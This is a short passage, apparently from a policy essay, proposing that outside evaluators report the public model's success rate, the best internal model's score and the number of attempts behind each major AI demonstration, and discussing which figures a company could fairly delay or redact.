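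Evaluators with enough access could fill that gap by publishing three numbers with each major demonstration: how often the public version succeeds at the same task, how well the best internal model does, and how many attempts the company made. The internal score might help rivals, so the company could reasonably ask evaluators to delay publishing it or to give a range. The company would find it hard to justify redacting the number of attempts, because it reveals very little about how the model works.
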